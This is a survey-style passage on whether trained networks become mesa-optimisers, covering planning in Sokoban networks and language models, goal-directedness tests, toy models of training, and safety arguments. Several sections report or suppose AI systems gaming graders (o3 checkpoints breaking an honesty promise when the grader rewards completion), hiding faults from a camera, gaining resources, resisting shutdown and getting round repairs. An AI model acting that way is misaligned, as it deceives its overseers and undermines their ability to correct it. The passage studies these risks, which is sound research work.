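In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small grid with walls. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Several research groups have studied a type of network called a DRC, which learns the game by reinforcement learning, without being given a model of the game to plan with. It has a memory and goes through three rounds of computation before each move.

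In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) set three conditions for saying that such a network plans. It must form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. For each square of the grid, they trained probes to predict which way the player would next step onto it and which way a box would next leave it, if ever. Together, the predictions usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. These routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and became more accurate when the player had to stand still for five steps before starting.

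To test whether the routes affected behaviour, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. They steered the network's activations to mark the squares on the short route as "never" and the start of the long route as the way to go, then counted how often the network solved the level by the long route. As a control, they repeated the experiment with steering vectors from random probes.

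| Layer steered | Player takes the long route | Control | Box takes the long route | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The controls are needed because even meaningless changes sometimes made the network take the long route. The difference between the columns is still large, particularly in the third layer, so the network uses these representations.

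The evidence for the middle condition, evaluation, was weaker. Bush and colleagues gave examples where the network first represented an obvious route for a box, then replaced it with a longer one when the obvious route turned out to be blocked. This looks like evaluation, but they did not identify what in the network did the evaluating.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had already found that such a network's plans predict its actions about 50 steps ahead. They also noticed that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more rounds of computation before it has to commit to a plan, and they showed that training encourages this behaviour.

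### How the plans are made

The next step was to work out the algorithm from the weights. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, examined all 96 channels of the network's memory. Each channel is a grid of numbers laid out like the level. In 59 of these channels, which the paper calls path channels, a high number on a square means a box or the player will move from there in a particular direction.

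Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps cut the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. The larger number of path channels explains only part of this difference, since erasing the stored information from 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the proportion by 41.3%.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network builds a plan roughly as follows:

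1. It marks the first few squares of possible paths next to boxes and targets.
2. It extends each path a few squares in every round of computation, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. It goes straight where it can and turns where it must.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase its last few steps, so that another path can take over.
4. If two paths leave the same box in different directions, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

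They confirmed the last step by removing the network's connections between the "down" and "right" channels and running it on a level with two equally good paths. Both paths then stayed active. They tested their account of the second step by multiplying by 1.4 the weights that extend paths. With this change, the network solved a 40-by-40 level, although it had trained only on 10-by-10 grids.

These weights encode which square a move in each direction leads to, which is part of a world model. The weights are fixed, so the network would presumably fail Kenton and colleagues' causal test if someone reversed the controls.

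### Whether the Sokoban network is a mesa-optimiser

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser that acts as an agent, which shows that such systems exist. They argue that the numbers in the path channels score each possible move. High numbers spread from the targets and negative numbers spread from obstacles, and the network chooses the path with the higher numbers.

During training the network lost 0.1 points for every step, so a short path was worth more than a long one. They also report that the path channels, unlike an ordinary score, do not record this difference. The network prefers short paths because it extends all paths at about the same speed, so a short one usually joins the box to the target first and suppresses its rival. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to make the network take the longer of two paths.

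The network could still be searching even though it doesn't score paths by length. Breadth-first search, a standard algorithm for finding routes, also extends every path one step at a time and stops when one reaches the destination. It finds a shortest route without comparing lengths, and computer scientists readily call it a search.

It is less clear whether the network has an objective. "This path takes a box to a target" could count as an objective function that each path either passes or fails. The network represents the targets and builds its paths from them, so on this reading it meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition. If the definition requires a score that ranks complete paths, the network meets it only in part, because the ranking depends largely on which path is finished first. The network is still the best evidence in this section that training alone can produce a search that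 controls behaviour.

It is also a harmless example of the mismatch that worried Filan. The network's own measure leaves out the reward's penalty for each step, but the network behaves much as if the penalty were included.

Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main mechanisms in four other networks with this design. But a DRC is unusually well suited to Sokoban because its memory has the same layout as the grid. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in another type of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a general-purpose network would learn to plan in a general environment.

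### Planned words in language models

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic, sometimes chooses a rhyming word before writing the line that ends with it. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its basic training consists of predicting the next token, so it could instead improvise the line and look for a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

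Researchers trained a second model to approximate Claude's workings using 30 million "features", many of which respond to a recognisable idea such as a word or a sound. When Claude had to continue a couplet after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before it wrote any of the next line. It then wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

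Lindsey and colleagues tested the features by intervening in Claude. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, Claude tended to end the line with "habit" and changed the words leading up to it, writing that the hunger was "a powerful habit". They could also make it end the line with "green", using a feature from another poem. The "green" intervention had an effect only when applied at the line break.

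"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports evidence that Claude planned words in advance in only about half of the poems examined, either because Claude does not always plan or because the method missed some features. Across all tasks, the method gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts tried, and the published examples come from those successes.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) used simpler tools to look for the same behaviour in 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They divided planning into forward planning, in which the model represents a later word in advance, and backward planning, in which it uses that representation to choose the words in between.

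A steering vector was a model's average activations at the end of lines rhyming with, for example, "light", minus the average for lines rhyming with "sing". Adding 1.5 times this vector at a single token was enough to change the rhyme of the following line. One model originally followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", so the words before the rhyme changed too.

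Steering may give a model a plan it would not have made by itself. Maar and colleagues therefore also tested lines that the models had written without steering. They removed the last word of each line and asked the same model to complete it without seeing the first line of the couplet. The models chose a word with the original rhyme more often than expected by chance, which suggests that the earlier words had been leading up to that rhyme. Maar and colleagues concluded that all the models they tested, including the smallest, plan in this way.

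*(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter standard and reaches a more cautious conclusion. By its definition, a model plans only if a single representation helps cause both a later word and the earlier words that prepare for it. Some models meet this standard in simple cases. For example, a feature for "accountant" makes them write "an" instead of "a", and removing the feature changes what they write. In rhyming couplets, models often settle on a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead unless someone steers them.

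The different conclusions are compatible if models often represent a rhyme in advance but make little use of it until near the end of the line. They may also store it in different places. Maar and colleagues found that steering worked consistently on the last word of the first line, whereas Ma and Rui used patching to test the line break.

None of these experiments shows a search in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. When features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together, the model has two candidate words and uses one. But a simple association between sounds could produce both candidates, and nobody has shown that the model predicts the line each would lead to and compares them. Planning a rhyme is also very different from planning to change something in the world. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024 and the largest open model tested has 32 billion parameters, so these experiments can't show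 how far ahead the strongest models of late 2026 plan.

### Whether models do as well as they can

A different way to study goals is to ask how hard a system tries. A model that fails at a task might lack the ability or might not be using it. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, MEG, does not separate these two cases. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to do so by comparing a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

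goal-directedness = ( *R*_actual − *R*_random ) ÷ ( *R*_able − *R*_random )

*R*_actual is the model's average result, *R*_random is the average result of acting at random, and *R*_able is the result the model would get if it fully used its abilities. A score of 1 means the model fully uses its abilities, even if they are weak, and 0 means it does no better than chance.

The tasks involved three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high:

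- **Information gathering:** measure the blocks with an unreliable ruler and build the highest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive effort:** given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- **Plan and execute:** do the same, but also build the towers, despite random errors and distracting text.
- **Combined:** do all of this without knowing the heights at the start.

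To estimate *R*_able, Everitt and colleagues tested each ability separately and then simulated a model that applied all of them. Suppose a model builds a tower from two of four blocks. Two random blocks reach 15 cm on average, and the best two reach about 17 cm. If the model's measuring skill should get it to 16.8 cm but its towers average 16.2 cm, its score is (16.2 − 15) ÷ (16.8 − 15), or about 0.67.

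Eight models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were tested in early 2025. Most scored below 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, with very high scores on planning and executing, but they too seemed to fall slightly short on information gathering. The gap was small enough that their true scores might have been 1.

The models' most common failing was measuring too little. A single ruler reading was typically off by 10% of a block's height, or about 1 cm for a 10 cm block. Averaging nine readings would cut that error to about a third. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each and got 10.17 and 10.29 cm for two of them, a difference far smaller than the likely error. It wrote that it should probably measure again, but started building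 without doing so.

The length of the conversation did not seem to be the main cause, although long conversations can make models perform worse. When Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the same steps one at a time in a single conversation, the models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped a little, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it perform worse.

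The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. The order was also similar, with some exceptions, in a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a property of the model and not only of the task. Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that anyone can measure goal-directedness objectively, but they accept that adjusting for ability could in theory remove some of the problem cases they raise.

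A low score is ambiguous because the formula covers only the goal in the prompt. If training has also taught a model to keep its answers short or finish quickly, it may stop measuring early in pursuit of those goals. Filan's controller could get a low score for the same reason, even while pursuing its own measure very effectively. A high score would not show that a model searches, since good habits could produce the same towers.

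### Search in written reasoning

Some of these runs do contain a search, in the text the model writes before answering. In one of them, Gemini 2.0 Flash had to divide blocks of 9.35, 7.91 and 6.39 cm into two towers so that the shorter tower was as tall as possible. It wrote out every division with the heights of both towers. The shorter tower would be 9.35, 7.91 or 6.39 cm, depending on which block stood alone, and the model chose the division that gave 9.35 cm.

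Here the options, their scores and the choice of the best one are all visible in the text. If the text counts as part of the system, this meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition more clearly than anything in the chess network. But the user supplied both the objective and the method, by stating in the instructions that the task effectively required assessing every arrangement. We can't tell from this run whether the weights contain an objective of the model's own.

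A model's written reasoning can also misrepresent how it reached its answer. Maar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which researchers biased models towards wrong answers, and the models wrote reasoning that justified those answers. To confirm that a written comparison determines the choice, someone would have to change the comparison, for example by altering one of the heights in the text, and check whether the model picks a different division.

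### A language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) made the most direct attempt to combine behavioural tests with probing. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid and asked it to reach a goal square one step at a time. About 97% of its moves were the best available on the smallest grids (7 by 7), compared with 79% on 15-by-15 grids and 67% on the most maze-like grids.

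Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference to any of the measures. A model that had learned to favour, for example, moving up and to the right would have done worse on some of these versions, so the result supports the idea that the model was heading for the goal.

Arghal and colleagues then used probes to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its activations. A small neural network could identify the contents of about 70% to 75% of the squares using activations from before the model began its written reasoning. On grids where the neural network identified 76%, a linear probe identified only 39%. The reconstructed maps were blurred, but on average they placed the player and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

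These maps can help account for mistaken beliefs, which were a problem for the outcome criterion and for MEG. Moving left is sensible if the model's map places the goal further left than it is. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches would occur by chance, since two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal in a fairly open grid. The real grid also accounted for more moves overall, with about 87% of all moves right on the real grid and 82.5% on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to reducing a blurred map to a single best guess. When they allowed several possible positions for the player and the goal, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did, but extra candidates also make it easier for any move to fit.

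Another probe predicted the next ten moves all at once. It got the next move right 66% of the time using activations from after the model had finished reasoning, compared with 42% using activations from before. For longer sequences, the earlier activations were more informative. With them, the probe got the first five moves exactly right 7.3% of the time, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. The model seems to start with a vague idea of the route and use the reasoning to decide on the next step.

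Interventions did not confirm that the model uses these maps and plans. Patching activations changed its moves only when done in every layer at once, and only at the tokens describing the grid or at the token just before the answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it another grid, so it doesn't reveal which representation matters. The causal evidence is much weaker than for the Sokoban network.

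The last tests added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in 100% of runs. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. It made few non-optimal moves in these grids, but 75% of them went towards the key. Another set of grids had two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key. The model collected the key in 67% of these runs. It reached the goal in 71% of them, slightly less often than the 76% in the same grids without a key.

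Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned from its training data to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competed with the goal in the prompt. They did not test this explanation. The results also do not show whether the model represents getting the key as a goal or is more likely to move towards the word "key" on a map.

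## How training could produce an unplanned optimiser

The designers of the Sokoban network rewarded it for solving levels, and training produced a network that builds routes, some of which suppress others. Hubinger and colleagues had explained in 2019 why training might produce an optimiser that nobody had planned. They expected this mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time, so they relied on theoretical arguments and an analogy with evolution.

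### The analogy with evolution

Roughly, evolution favours organisms that pass on more copies of their genes. Plants do this without planning, but people can also search for new plans. This is how they came to build computers, even though evolution never selected anyone for building one. People's plans serve their own goals, so some decide not to have children. In Hubinger and colleagues' terms, evolution is the base optimiser and the brain is a mesa-optimiser whose objective differs from evolution's.

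The analogy with evolution shows that a process which only favours good results can produce something that plans, but not how often this happens. Most of evolution's products, including plants, do not plan. Hubinger and colleagues offered it as "an evocative analogy" and to some extent an existence proof, and did not expect it to survive close scrutiny.

They also pointed out that evolution, unlike gradient descent, shapes brains only indirectly. It changes DNA, a fairly short description that has to produce a very detailed brain. This favours brains that rely on a few general methods, such as search, over brains with a separate response for every occasion. Gradient descent has no such bottleneck because it adjusts each weight directly.

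### Why varied tasks might favour an optimiser

Hubinger and colleagues' main argument starts from the idea that doing well at a task takes a minimum amount of optimisation. They measured this in bits, as Yudkowsky did, with each bit halving the number of policies still under consideration. Training can do this optimising in advance, or the trained model can do it while it runs. For noughts and crosses, optimising in advance is enough, because a few simple rules give perfect play.

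A toy model compares the two. It has four quantities:

- *P* is the optimisation power that training applies in total, in bits. It is roughly proportional to the number of training steps.
- *N* is the number of different situations the trained model has to handle, each of which needs a completely different policy.
- *x* is the number of bits that the trained model contributes by its own optimising in each situation.
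- *f*(*x*) is the number of bits that training has to spend to produce a model capable of this.

Training spends the rest of its power, *P* − *f*(*x*), on tuning the model's responses directly. Since no two situations need the same policy, it has to divide this tuning among all *N* of them. The model's own optimising needs no such division, because the model can apply all of it to whichever situation it is in. The total for each situation is therefore:

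( *P* − *f*(*x*) ) ÷ *N* + *x*

Hubinger and colleagues assumed that training would settle on the value of *x* that maximises this total. Suppose, for illustration, that *P* is 100 and *f*(*x*) is *x*². The total is then highest at *x* = *N*/2, unless that would use more than the 100 bits available.

| Situations (*N*) | Best *x* | Bits from tuning | Total bits per situation | Total if the model does no optimising |
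|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

With two situations, training contributes nearly all the optimisation, and an optimiser adds only half a bit to the total. With 20, the best result comes from using all of it to build an optimiser. With more than 20, *x* stays at 10 because training has no more to use.

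Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged that the model makes "many questionable simplifying assumptions". One is that we can count situations. A cleaning robot that works in 20 houses faces 20 floor plans but perhaps only a few kinds of stain, so the number of situations, *N*, depends on how finely one divides the task. A second assumption, that every situation needs its own policy, matters even more. The rule "scrub anything dark" works in all 20 houses. If enough rules carry over like this, training can tune them once, and there is much less need for an optimiser.

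The result also depends on *f*. Suppose search is useless until training has used 60 bits on its basic parts, so *f*(*x*) is 60 + *x*² for any *x* above zero. With ten situations, the best model that searches now reaches only 6.5 bits, compared with 10 for one that does not. With 20 situations, the model that searches still does better, reaching 6.3 bits compared with 5. The argument therefore still holds, but tasks must be more varied before an optimiser is worthwhile.

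### Simplicity, speed, memory and human behaviour

A second argument is that a search program can have a shorter description than a list of the actions it would choose. A model could get through one maze with 10,000 left-or-right turnings by storing the correct turn at each, which takes 10,000 bits. A general path-finding program is the same length however long the maze is. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it could produce a program that solves any maze, even though training used only one. Compression does not help when there is no pattern to exploit, as when a network has to memorise random labels.

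Training favours simplicity to some extent. Developers sometimes add a penalty for large weights, and neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their data even without one. Limiting a network's size has a similar effect, because the network has to fit as much good behaviour as possible into limited space. But a very small network may have no room for an optimiser, and Hubinger and colleagues thought that larger and more flexible networks were more likely to contain one.

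A preference for speed makes training less likely to produce an optimiser. Searching takes time while the model is running, so a penalty on running time favours models that apply good rules worked out during training. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest or shallowest circuit for a task can never be a mesa-optimiser.

Memory makes search easier because a network that can store intermediate results can spread its calculation over several steps. The Sokoban network had such a memory, and language models can use their written reasoning in much the same way.

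Hubinger and colleagues also considered training environments that include people. People often plan, so a model that predicts what they will do may need some machinery for planning, which it could then use for its own choices. The same applies when people only produced the training data. For example, a model can better predict the next move in a written account of a chess game if it works out what the player is trying to do. Nearly all of a language model's early training consists of predicting text that people produced.

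### Whether training can get there in small steps

The toy model lets training go directly to the best value of *x*, but gradient descent has to improve the weights a little at a time. Hubinger and colleagues call a learned algorithm reachable if there is a path to it along which performance rises more or less steadily. Half a search algorithm may not improve performance at all, in which case gradient descent gets no signal to build that half and may settle on rules of thumb instead.

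Training can nevertheless produce complex policies in stages. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) predicts that reinforcement learning will start with simple, poor policies and move to complex, better ones. In a grid world, a policy's regret (how much less reward it earns than the best policy) fell in sudden steps as a measure of its complexity rose. A search algorithm might develop this way if each part of it were useful by itself, but the experiment did not test for search.

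A language model also has a head start, because it has already learned from human text before reinforcement learning begins. Its behaviour at that point strongly affects the result. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), models learned from examples in which the familiar action of using a key usually worked, but switching to a hammer was sometimes better. When the switch appeared in 1 of every 23 decisions in the examples, 9 out of 10 runs in one setting learned to make it, and reinforcement learning closed 83% of the gap to the best possible policy. When the switch was too rare, reinforcement learning strengthened the preference for the key and made the models perform worse than before.

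One result partly contradicts the paper's title. In one run the model never tried the hammer under one of the game's rules, yet its probability of switching under that rule rose by 93 percentage points, presumably because learning carried over from other rules. A strategy can therefore spread to situations where training has never rewarded it.

A complete planning algorithm may be very hard to reach from random weights, but a model that already writes plans some of the time, because it learned from text in which people do, only has to write them more often. The objection that planning is hard to reach through training is therefore weaker for today's language models than for the networks Hubinger and colleagues mostly had in mind.

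### Whether gradient descent favours search at all

Even if gradient descent can reach a search algorithm, it may favour something else. In 2022, *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* criticised the argument from compression because description length ignores how long a program takes to run. One of the shortest programs for sorting a list is bogosort, which shuffles the list at random until it is in order. For ten items, this takes about 3.6 million shuffles on average.

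Gradient descent, by contrast, looks for the best use of a fixed amount of computation, such as 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications and additions each, with 100 kilobytes of working memory. Any computation a network uses to compare bad options is unavailable for running a better policy. On this view, the idea that search is the natural solution comes from human programmers, who value short code because it is easy to write and understand.

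The essay limited its argument to systems that compare many candidates, which Demski calls selection, so gradient descent might still produce a controller that represents a goal and steers towards it. The essay also made an exception for tasks with few shortcuts, such as finding a way through random mazes, where gradient descent might favour search. Sokoban is roughly this kind of task, so the route-building in those networks does not count against the essay's argument.

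One commenter thought the essay's idea of search was too narrow. Someone solving a hard problem spends most of her time on smaller problems, analogies and abstractions, and may consider only a few complete solutions. The commenter would still call this search, because the same methods can be applied to a wide range of objectives to find something that scores well on each. The author replied that some ways of solving problems never involve considering a wrong answer. For example, Gauss–Jordan elimination calculates the solution to a set of linear equations directly.

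The disagreement is partly about words. Filan's worry would apply to a controller that was good at finding ways to hide dirt from its camera, even if it considered only three. But the essay gives a good reason not to expect a network to contain a long list of scored options.

Another reply revived the compression argument by arguing that simple behaviours may correspond to more settings of the weights than complicated ones, so training from a random starting point is more likely to find them. The author replied that this needs further assumptions. If a model just multiplies its input by a square table of numbers, its behaviour generally has no shorter description than the table itself.

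A network can do only a fixed amount of computation in a single pass, but this has become less of an obstacle since 2022. A language model that reasons in writing makes a new pass for every token and can refer back to what it has written. Gemini 2.0 Flash used this method to list every way of dividing its blocks. Developers also reward such models for correct final answers, so training can strengthen a written search wherever searching helps the model reach them.

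### Reward-seeking in language models

Hubinger and colleagues suggested that developers could make mesa-optimisers less likely by training many specialised systems, each on a narrow range of tasks. Developers of leading language models have instead trained general systems on a wide range of tasks. According to *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs* (Lambert, 2026), reinforcement learning for AI agents now uses about a million environments and, on balance, more computing power than the earlier training on text. If varied training favours general strategies, the effect should appear in these models.

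One strategy that could work on nearly every training task is to work out what the grader, the automated process that scores a model's outputs, rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Ordinary testing can't detect this, because a reward-seeker and a model aimed at the intended task behave alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

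The researchers therefore trained two copies of the same model on invented documents to give them different beliefs. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing the task, while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might have disbelieved them or recognised that it was being tested.

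Højmark and colleagues did this with checkpoints (copies of a model saved at various points in its training) from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
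| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

More training could have made the model more responsive to the documents in general. Another set of tests makes this less likely. It used 14 coding tasks, with documents that described style preferences, such as double quotation marks. As training went on, the model increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over those of other authorities, but the results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other authorities.

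The effect may not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Differences in the amount or kind of training could explain this, but nobody has shown which difference matters.

A reward-seeker is also not necessarily a mesa-optimiser. The experiment resembles Kenton and colleagues' causal test, since it changes what a model believes its actions will cause and checks whether its behaviour changes. The late checkpoint passes in this respect, but the percentages would be the same whether it searches for the output that the grader would score highest or follows a simple rule such as "do what the grader likes" without comparing options.

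### How far this bears out the toy model

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for studying why traits become more or less common during reinforcement learning. The framework measures the separate pressures that training puts on a trait, and the researchers checked it on several training set-ups and models. Such measurements could help test arguments about training that have so far been mostly qualitative.

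One of those arguments is that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. An earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, puts this in mathematical form. It divides an AI's attempts at a task into those that involve reasoning about the reward and those that rely on local skills. Each approach improves with practice, partly carries over to similar environments, and becomes more common when it gets more reward. Reward-seeking becomes dominant if it starts out more effective or improves fast enough. In the simulations, the rarer it was at the start, the more environments it needed to become dominant.

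A simplified calculation shows how a variety of environments favours a general strategy over a local skill. Suppose training consists of 1,000 attempts, divided equally among the environments. A local skill gains one unit from each attempt in its own environment and nothing from the others. A general strategy gains the same, plus a tenth of a unit from each attempt elsewhere. With ten environments, the local skill gains 100 units and the general strategy 190. With 100 environments, the local skill gains 10 units and the general strategy 109.

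The 2019 formula has the same structure. Its first term, the tuning for each situation, shrinks as *N* grows, while the second term, *x*, does not. In both models, variety favours whatever is useful in many situations, because anything more specialised gets less practice.

The 2019 model describes the spread of the ability to optimise, with any objective that happened to do well in training, while the newer *Physics of RL* describes the spread of reward-seeking, a particular aim that a model can pursue with or without search. *Physics of RL* also takes account of how common a strategy is at the start and how well it transfers, which the 2019 model leaves out. It therefore supports the general idea that variety favours strategies that transfer, but it is also a toy model and does not show that the strategy will be an optimiser.

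The traits that spread through training do not have to include reward-seeking. Arithmetic also generalises well, according to the discussion under *Physics of RL*. Another suggestion there is that the model should account for the burden of maintaining an extra skill, because reward-seeking that depends on local skills in every environment may not be worth learning. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), at OpenAI, found that reinforcement learning aimed at beneficial traits improved behaviour across dozens of benchmarks, including in areas the training had not covered. The traits that spread can therefore be the ones developers intended.

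Varied training may not produce a single general strategy. *Optimisation over non-stationary distributions creates weirder minds* suggests that when training switches between objectives, the outcome depends partly on whether the model can tell the environments apart. If it can, it may learn a separate policy for each. A reward-seeker might therefore think about graders in coding tasks but never in ordinary conversation. This is why Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a given range of inputs.

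### Turning a predictor into an agent

A system can also become an agent after training, when somebody connects a model to other software. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth*, a story from 2022, imagines a very capable text predictor. Its developer has good reasons to think it harmless, because it has no goals of its own and no memory, and can compute only for the length of one pass through the network.

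The developer asks it for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. He asks for a better way. It replies with a short program that does three things:

1. It asks the model for a list of ideas for getting paperclips.
2. For each idea, it asks the model to write code that carries the idea out.
3. It runs all of that code.

The predictor can suggest this without a hidden motive, because it has learned to give good answers and a program that keeps querying a capable model is a good answer to the question. In the story, the developer reads the program and decides not to run it.

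The story then describes what could have happened if he had. The program might have crashed, or ordered an absurd number of paperclips. Or a later request to the model might have produced code to improve the process itself, for example by including the time left in subsequent requests. Further changes could have added a database of results, allowing one group of programs to coordinate its work and shut down the others. All this development would have taken place in the programs around the model, while its weights stayed the same.

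The original program barely counts as an optimiser because it runs every idea without comparing any of them. It has a goal and acts on the world, so it is an agent in the simplest sense. It would meet Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser only if someone, or the model itself, added a step that scored the ideas and kept the best. Under Flint's definition, the model, programs and surroundings together are an optimiser if they keep moving towards more paperclips when something gets in the way.

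A commenter on *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* complained that it presents an intuition as an argument. The commenter objected in particular to the suggestion that agency and optimisation power are independent, calling this false on any reasonable definition of the two. The story does skip a difficult step. A program that fails on its first two errors never starts improving itself, and the story assumes that the model is good enough to prevent this.

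Its more modest point, that a predictor can become part of an agent without any change to its weights, is now plainly true. Willison's definition of an agent as "tools in a loop" fits the paperclip program quite well, and developers now build such loops on purpose. They also train models to work inside these loops, so the leading models are no longer pure predictors like the one in the story.

The check that Filan wanted could miss an optimiser that arises this way. Someone who inspected only the predictor's weights could correctly conclude that the predictor pursues no goal, and the paperclip program, read on its own, would be a few harmless-looking lines. Most of the instructions that determine what the combined system does would not exist until it was running.

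## Why an unrecognised agent would be a safety risk

Suppose an inspector reads the paperclip program, sees a few harmless lines and approves it as a tool. The argument that this kind of mistake is dangerous has four premises:

1. An optimiser stays competent in situations that nobody tested, because it chooses actions for their effects.
2. Its objective may match the intended one only in training.
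3. Strong pursuit of a slightly wrong objective has extreme results, and many objectives give a system reasons to gain resources and stop people from switching it off.
4. Tests may not distinguish such a system from a harmless one with the same record.

If all four are true, a developer who thinks the system is a tool will give it access that she would refuse an agent with unknown goals. She will then be reassured by its good record until conditions change. Much of this argument comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who made it about mesa-optimisers.

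### Competence outside the tests

A mesa-optimiser works out its actions from its mesa-objective, so Hubinger and colleagues expected it to keep pursuing that objective when its surroundings change. One of Filan's readers illustrated the idea with a superintelligent bottle cap that is dedicated to staying on its bottle and can manufacture whatever it needs. An ordinary cap stays on only in a narrow range of circumstances, but people could probably never get the superintelligent one off, even by a method its makers had not thought of.

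Most software becomes useless when conditions change too much, but an optimiser with the wrong objective can still pursue that objective effectively. Suppose the cleaning robot's developers notice that it hides stains under dust sheets and remove all the sheets. A robot with a fixed habit of pulling sheets over stains will stop hiding them, but one that ranks its options by the camera reading each would produce will switch to the next best one, such as pushing a rug over the stain.

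This competence depends on the robot's model of the world, so the premise applies best to systems that can learn about a change while running, as language models can from a message.

Systems that are not agents also do great harm. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. The engineers' first attempt at a repair made things worse because they had misdiagnosed the fault, not because the software was working against them.

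The usual reply to the objection is that an agent could try to get round a repair. This shows that agents can cause a different kind of harm, though not necessarily a greater one. Even the difference in kind is not absolute, since bacteria overcome antibiotics by evolving resistance, without planning. Developers have reason to check for agency because it changes which remedies will work, but a system found not to be an agent could still be very dangerous.

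### The maze with red doors

Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the gap between objectives with a system that learns to find its way through mazes. It earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In training every door is red, so aiming for doors and aiming for red things earn the same reward. If the system is then put in a maze with a blue door and some red objects that are not doors, it might go to the door, or it might go just as reliably to a red object.

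"Risks from Learned Optimization" calls a mesa-optimiser robustly aligned if its objective still matches the base objective in new conditions, and pseudo-aligned if the two match only on the training data. Closing the gap between the two objectives is the inner alignment problem. The outer alignment problem is to make the base objective match what the programmers want. A cleaning robot has an inner alignment problem if its trainers rewarded clean floors but it ranks options by how low its camera reading will be. If they had rewarded low camera readings instead, the problem would have been an outer one.

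Experiments have produced the same kind of failure. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play CoinRun, a game where the player has to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the network often avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end, which showed that its ability had carried over to the new levels without the intended goal.

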